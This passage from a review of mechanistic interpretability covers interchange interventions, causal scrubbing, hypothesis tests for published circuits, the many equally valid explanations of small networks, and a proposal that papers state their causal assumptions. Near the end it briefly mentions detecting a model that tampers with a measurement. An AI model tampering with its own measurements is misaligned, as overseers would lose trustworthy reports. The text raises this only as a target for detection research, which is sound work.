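The network answers False on both inputs, so the patch can't have produced True by copying the source's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, or 531,441 combinations if the two comparisons come from different sources. The hand-built network passes every test.

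In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely occupy separate neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute between Makelov and Wu, looks for a rotation of the activation space that separates them, but someone still has to propose the algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss causal structure that is there.

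Mediation analysis is a special case of this framework in which the algorithm is a chain from input to mediator to output. Geiger and colleagues show that the chain is correct if the indirect effect through a hidden vector equals the total effect. But this equality shows only that the information passes through the vector, not which variable the vector represents.

### Changing everything that shouldn't matter

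Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes making all the changes that should leave a model's behaviour intact, then checking whether the behaviour persists. An interchange intervention, by contrast, changes a variable to see whether the output changes as predicted.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. We hypothesize that part A detects whether the first exceeds 3, part B detects whether the second does, and part D outputs whether at least one of them does, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. Under this hypothesis, when the network processes (5, 6, 7), we may replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. We may replace C's activation with its activation on any input.

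The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes a random replacement wherever the hypothesis permits one. It makes all the replacements in the same run, so one number can summarise the whole hypothesis. In the study of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance with shuffled labels. A hypothesis about three heads and how some of them compute their results scored 88%. Another version, with details about a different head, scored 84%, and combining all the details lowered the score to 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

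Redwood Research also used the score to improve an account of induction heads in a model with two attention layers. The simplest account recovered 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after they let the heads compare three consecutive tokens, allowed more information from the current position, and treated three earlier heads separately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later made similar revisions using path patching.

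A high causal scrubbing score doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is right. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too high if it leaves out a component that hurts the model's performance. Ignoring the negative name movers, for instance, could make the remaining heads appear to explain all of the model's performance on the indirect object task. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the score most, which would expose such omissions if the adversary can find them.

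### Statistical tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test circuits without requiring an algorithm for them. They start from three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the other way round. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the probability that Δ is positive must be within a small tolerance of 1/2.
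- **Independence:** after researchers knock out the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Any dependence means that the remainder still has information relevant to the task.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from those.

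A circuit passes if the data don't give enough evidence against the property. These are the results for six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

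The circuits from trained models are still far from random. Shi and colleagues think the circuits could be improved, and removing 20% of the connections from two of them hardly affected how well those two approximated the model.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit would fail if its logit difference were 3.49 on every prompt and the model's were 3.50, but it would pass if its logit difference were 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is a bad approximation. The independence failures are more informative, because they show that the proposed circuit doesn't contain everything the model uses for the task.

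None of these tests asks whether another circuit would pass too.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check this exhaustively. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

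They looked for explanations in two ways. One was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork without the other neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then searched for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Each label had to be consistent with the neuron's activations and with the labels of the neurons feeding it. They found an average of 535.8 valid labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

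One neuron can get two labels, depending on which activations count as "on". Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. The disagreement comes partly from insisting on a binary label, since a better description of this neuron is that it adds its inputs.

The other approach was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are 56 ways to compute XOR with AND, OR and negation in formulas of the depth Méloux and colleagues considered. They tested two of these algorithms and found 159 mappings to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, after discarding mappings that a broader one already covered. So the strictest of the causal tests did not determine which algorithm the network uses or which neurons implement it.

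As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

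The explanations disagree less than the counts suggest, because a perfect circuit need not be minimal. Some of the 85 may be other circuits with superfluous parts. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits still couldn't single out one explanation, and they ask why a different circuit should be rejected for having one more node.

It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to language models, which have far more components. This should create more alternatives, but language models also have to use those components for many tasks. The largest network in the study, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, has 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't evidence about transformers,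 but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

### Alignments that can fit anything

The number of valid explanations also depends on how flexibly we can match variables to activations. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, which is enough if models represent variables as directions. Geiger and colleagues allow for nonlinear maps because some small recurrent networks seem to represent information in other ways.

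With no limit on the map, passing the test is not evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm. Suppose a network computes XOR, and the proposed algorithm computes OR and NAND, then combines them with AND. An interchange intervention can set both OR and NAND to 0. No input produces this combination, but the algorithm predicts an output of 0 for it. If the map is a rotation, it determines which activation represents the combination, and the algorithm fails the test if the network outputs 1 for that activation. An unrestricted map can instead assign the combination to an unused activation for which the network outputs 0. The output then matches the algorithm's prediction, whether or not the network computes OR or NAND.

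In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm. They also reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. A perfect score is therefore evidence that a network implements an algorithm only if we also make an assumption about how the network encodes the algorithm's variables.

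### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Finding several circuits doesn't necessarily mean finding several mechanisms, because two circuits may differ only in which of two equivalent routes they include.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, the model reads a series of unrelated words, then sees the first five again and has to continue with the sixth. The rule was the same in all five conditions. Four used words from different frequency bands in the training text, and the fifth was a mixed control. The researchers ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

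The circuits differed a lot, with an average Jaccard index of 0.366 between circuits from different frequency bands in the largest model. But the index was only 0.385 for circuits from the same band, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Only 21–27% of the connections in that model recurred in all three samples of a band. Even so, a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own.

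Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the bands have their own mechanisms by starting with the connections that all five conditions shared and adding the ones they describe as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the other conditions, or 97% as much. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared connections lacked, except in the smallest model, whose results were too unstable to judge.

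In every model, the added connections closed the whole gap between the shared core and the full circuit, although Bayat Makou and colleagues say elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added connections may therefore have included some that several conditions share, which would make the transfer less surprising. Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger.

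When activations were swapped between prompts from different frequency bands, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the model may already have retrieved the answer, so the swaps show that it represents the answer in the same way across bands, but not that it retrieves the answer in the same way. Better evidence for a common mechanism is that the shared connections include most of the heads that copy repeated text, namely the previous token heads and induction heads.

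A control experiment shows that the method can detect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to look up a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and lookup on MLP layers. The average Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Adding the components specific to one rule did not help with the other. In a smaller study of verb agreement in the Pythia models, circuits again differed in structure but transferred well between frequency bands.

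How researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component that appears in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raises the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits with the same components but different selected connections would be identical when evaluated this way.

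Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits aren't enough to show different mechanisms, and that a single circuit doesn't uniquely identify a mechanism. Their evidence comes from one family of models and two simple tasks, and their circuits don't distinguish between token positions or between features within a component. Their work makes the results of Méloux and colleagues less alarming for readers who want to know the general algorithm, but not for those who need to know which connections carry it out.

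### One diagram, several mechanisms

Conversely, two researchers can agree on the diagram but disagree on the mechanism. In the earlier example from Kadu and colleagues, head A feeds head B, and patching either head alone can't distinguish an output of a + b from one of a + b + 5a(b − a). Both mechanisms have the same diagram because they have the same two heads and connection between them.

The untested shares of 30% and 71.4% come from counting coefficients. Suppose the output is a polynomial in a and b of degree three or less, which has ten coefficients. Patching B with many different values leaves a at its clean value, so the output is a cubic in b alone, with four coefficients. Patching A and letting B respond linearly gives another cubic in one variable. The two curves meet at the clean state, so together they give 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent constraints on the ten coefficients. The remaining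 three, or 30%, correspond to a(b − a) multiplied by 1, a or b, all of which are zero at every point tested.

With five heads instead of two, a polynomial of the same degree has 56 coefficients. Patching the heads one at a time tests only 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 of them and leaves the other 40 (71.4%) untested, no matter how many values the researchers try.

This calculation assumes that each head responds linearly to changes in earlier ones. Kadu and colleagues find that nonlinear connections make it harder for an interaction to stay hidden. If A's signal reaches B through a simple form of normalisation, a nonzero polynomial must have degree five or more to be zero along both curves. If the signal passes through a softmax over two positions, only the zero polynomial is zero along both.

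Their 185 runs on trained models fit this pattern, since single patches could detect every difference between cubic mechanisms, though usually much more weakly than joint patches. The runs used GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and summarised each attention layer's output as one number. In 180 runs, the advantage of joint patching was larger for the interaction that the connection predicts than for 95% of randomly chosen ones. These results concern only what each experiment could detect, so they don't show that the models contain such interactions.

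To look for an actual interaction, Kadu and colleagues set both heads directly. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is v, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. The four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

It measures how much B's effect changes when A changes, like the interaction effect INT but with a second head in place of the prompt. When both heads move from 0 to 1, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for a + b and 2 + 4 − 1 + 0 = 5 for the other mechanism. Single patches provide only Y(0, v), Y(0, 0), and the output when A changes and B is left to respond.

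The median change of 2.62% in the indirect object circuit comes from this contrast, with the four S-inhibition heads as A and the three name movers as B. That figure averages over 256 combinations of replacement values, and for the worst combination the median was 17.4%. In a repeat of the experiment on 24 new prompts, the contrasts stayed within limits set in advance in all eight templates.

However, the test sets the name mover's output to a chosen value, so the S-inhibition heads can't influence which name it copies, which is their main role in the circuit. The small contrast shows only that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively afterwards. This is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same heads, because their experiments let the name movers' outputs change.

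Kadu and colleagues also could not have predicted the contrast from single patches. When they fitted a cubic polynomial to those measurements and used it to predict the joint measurements, the median error was 7.45 logits. Guessing zero gave an error of 0.010. The missing runs require two extra forward passes per combination, so there is little reason to extrapolate.

### Should papers state their assumptions?

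Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state the assumptions under which their measurements would support their causal claims. They call the usual practice "validation metric substitution", in which a paper reports, for example, a high faithfulness score as though it showed that the proposed mechanism is the cause. Many incompatible explanations can have a perfect score, as in the XOR networks.

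They want papers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

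For the indirect object circuit, following the proposal would have meant stating the three assumptions behind activation patching, including that the 26 heads account for all the relevant routes. The proposal doesn't prescribe a theory of causation, and it exempts papers that make no causal claims.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to show that the problem is common. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without further argument, and three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished validation metrics from causal support.

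This audit is limited evidence because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. Some of the judgements also seem harsh. Lin and Liu record no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have refuted its assumptions, but the paper's search for sets of heads that break completeness was such a test, and the circuit failed it. They also fault the paper for not addressing dormant pathways, a problem that Makelov and colleagues raised only later.

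In a second audit, two independent coders assessed 30 papers. They too found no dedicated section, and they judged that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so their failure to find a section is little evidence that the papers lack one. The coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases, not much more than expected by chance given how often they used each category. Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts are uncertain and say the proposal doesn't depend on them.

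That seems right, since the argument for disclosure is mainly logical. The more serious worry is that authors would copy a standard list of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu respond that reviewers should look for real tests and possible refutations. Disclosure also can't make a circuit identifiable, but readers would learn from it which alternatives the experiments haven't excluded.

### Is a unique explanation necessary?

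Some researchers would reply that an explanation only has to be useful. If it lets us predict or control what a model does, it may not matter that others would work equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motions in different terms, without deciding which is true. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view sympathetically, although their results are the best evidence that explanations aren't unique. Wu and colleagues likewise defended distributed alignment search partly on the grounds that its results can predict and manipulate a model's behaviour.

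There is a good argument for this position. Suppose two explanations fit all the evidence so far. Choosing the wrong one does no harm unless they predict different results for some prompt or intervention that we will eventually care about. In that case, we can run the experiment and see which is right, and such experiments are unusually easy to run on language models. On this view, researchers only have to settle the differences that affect what they want to do, as the four-point test did for one pair of roles in the indirect object circuit, and never have to prove in general that a circuit is unique.

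Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, later wrote in a comment that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy, and that he doesn't expect anyone to. He recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they do on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement. Low causal scrubbing scores contributed to the team's decision to stop working on interpretability. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models that do modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test.

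Judging a method by its results works well when we can test the intended use in advance. If the aim is to edit a fact, we can try the edit without first identifying a unique circuit. Hase and colleagues showed that the success of such edits depends much more on the layer edited than on the tracing effect.

The argument that we can always run the deciding experiment works less well when the explanation has to replace tests that we can't run. For example, we might want to conclude from a circuit that a model has no other route to some harmful behaviour, or that a safeguard will still work after further training has changed many components at once. Two explanations can fit every experiment so far and still imply different answers in these cases. The argument also assumes that someone has thought of the alternative and can produce the conditions in which it matters. For the two mechanisms of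 Kadu and colleagues, that meant patching both heads together. A model with thousands of heads and neurons has far too many combinations to try them all.
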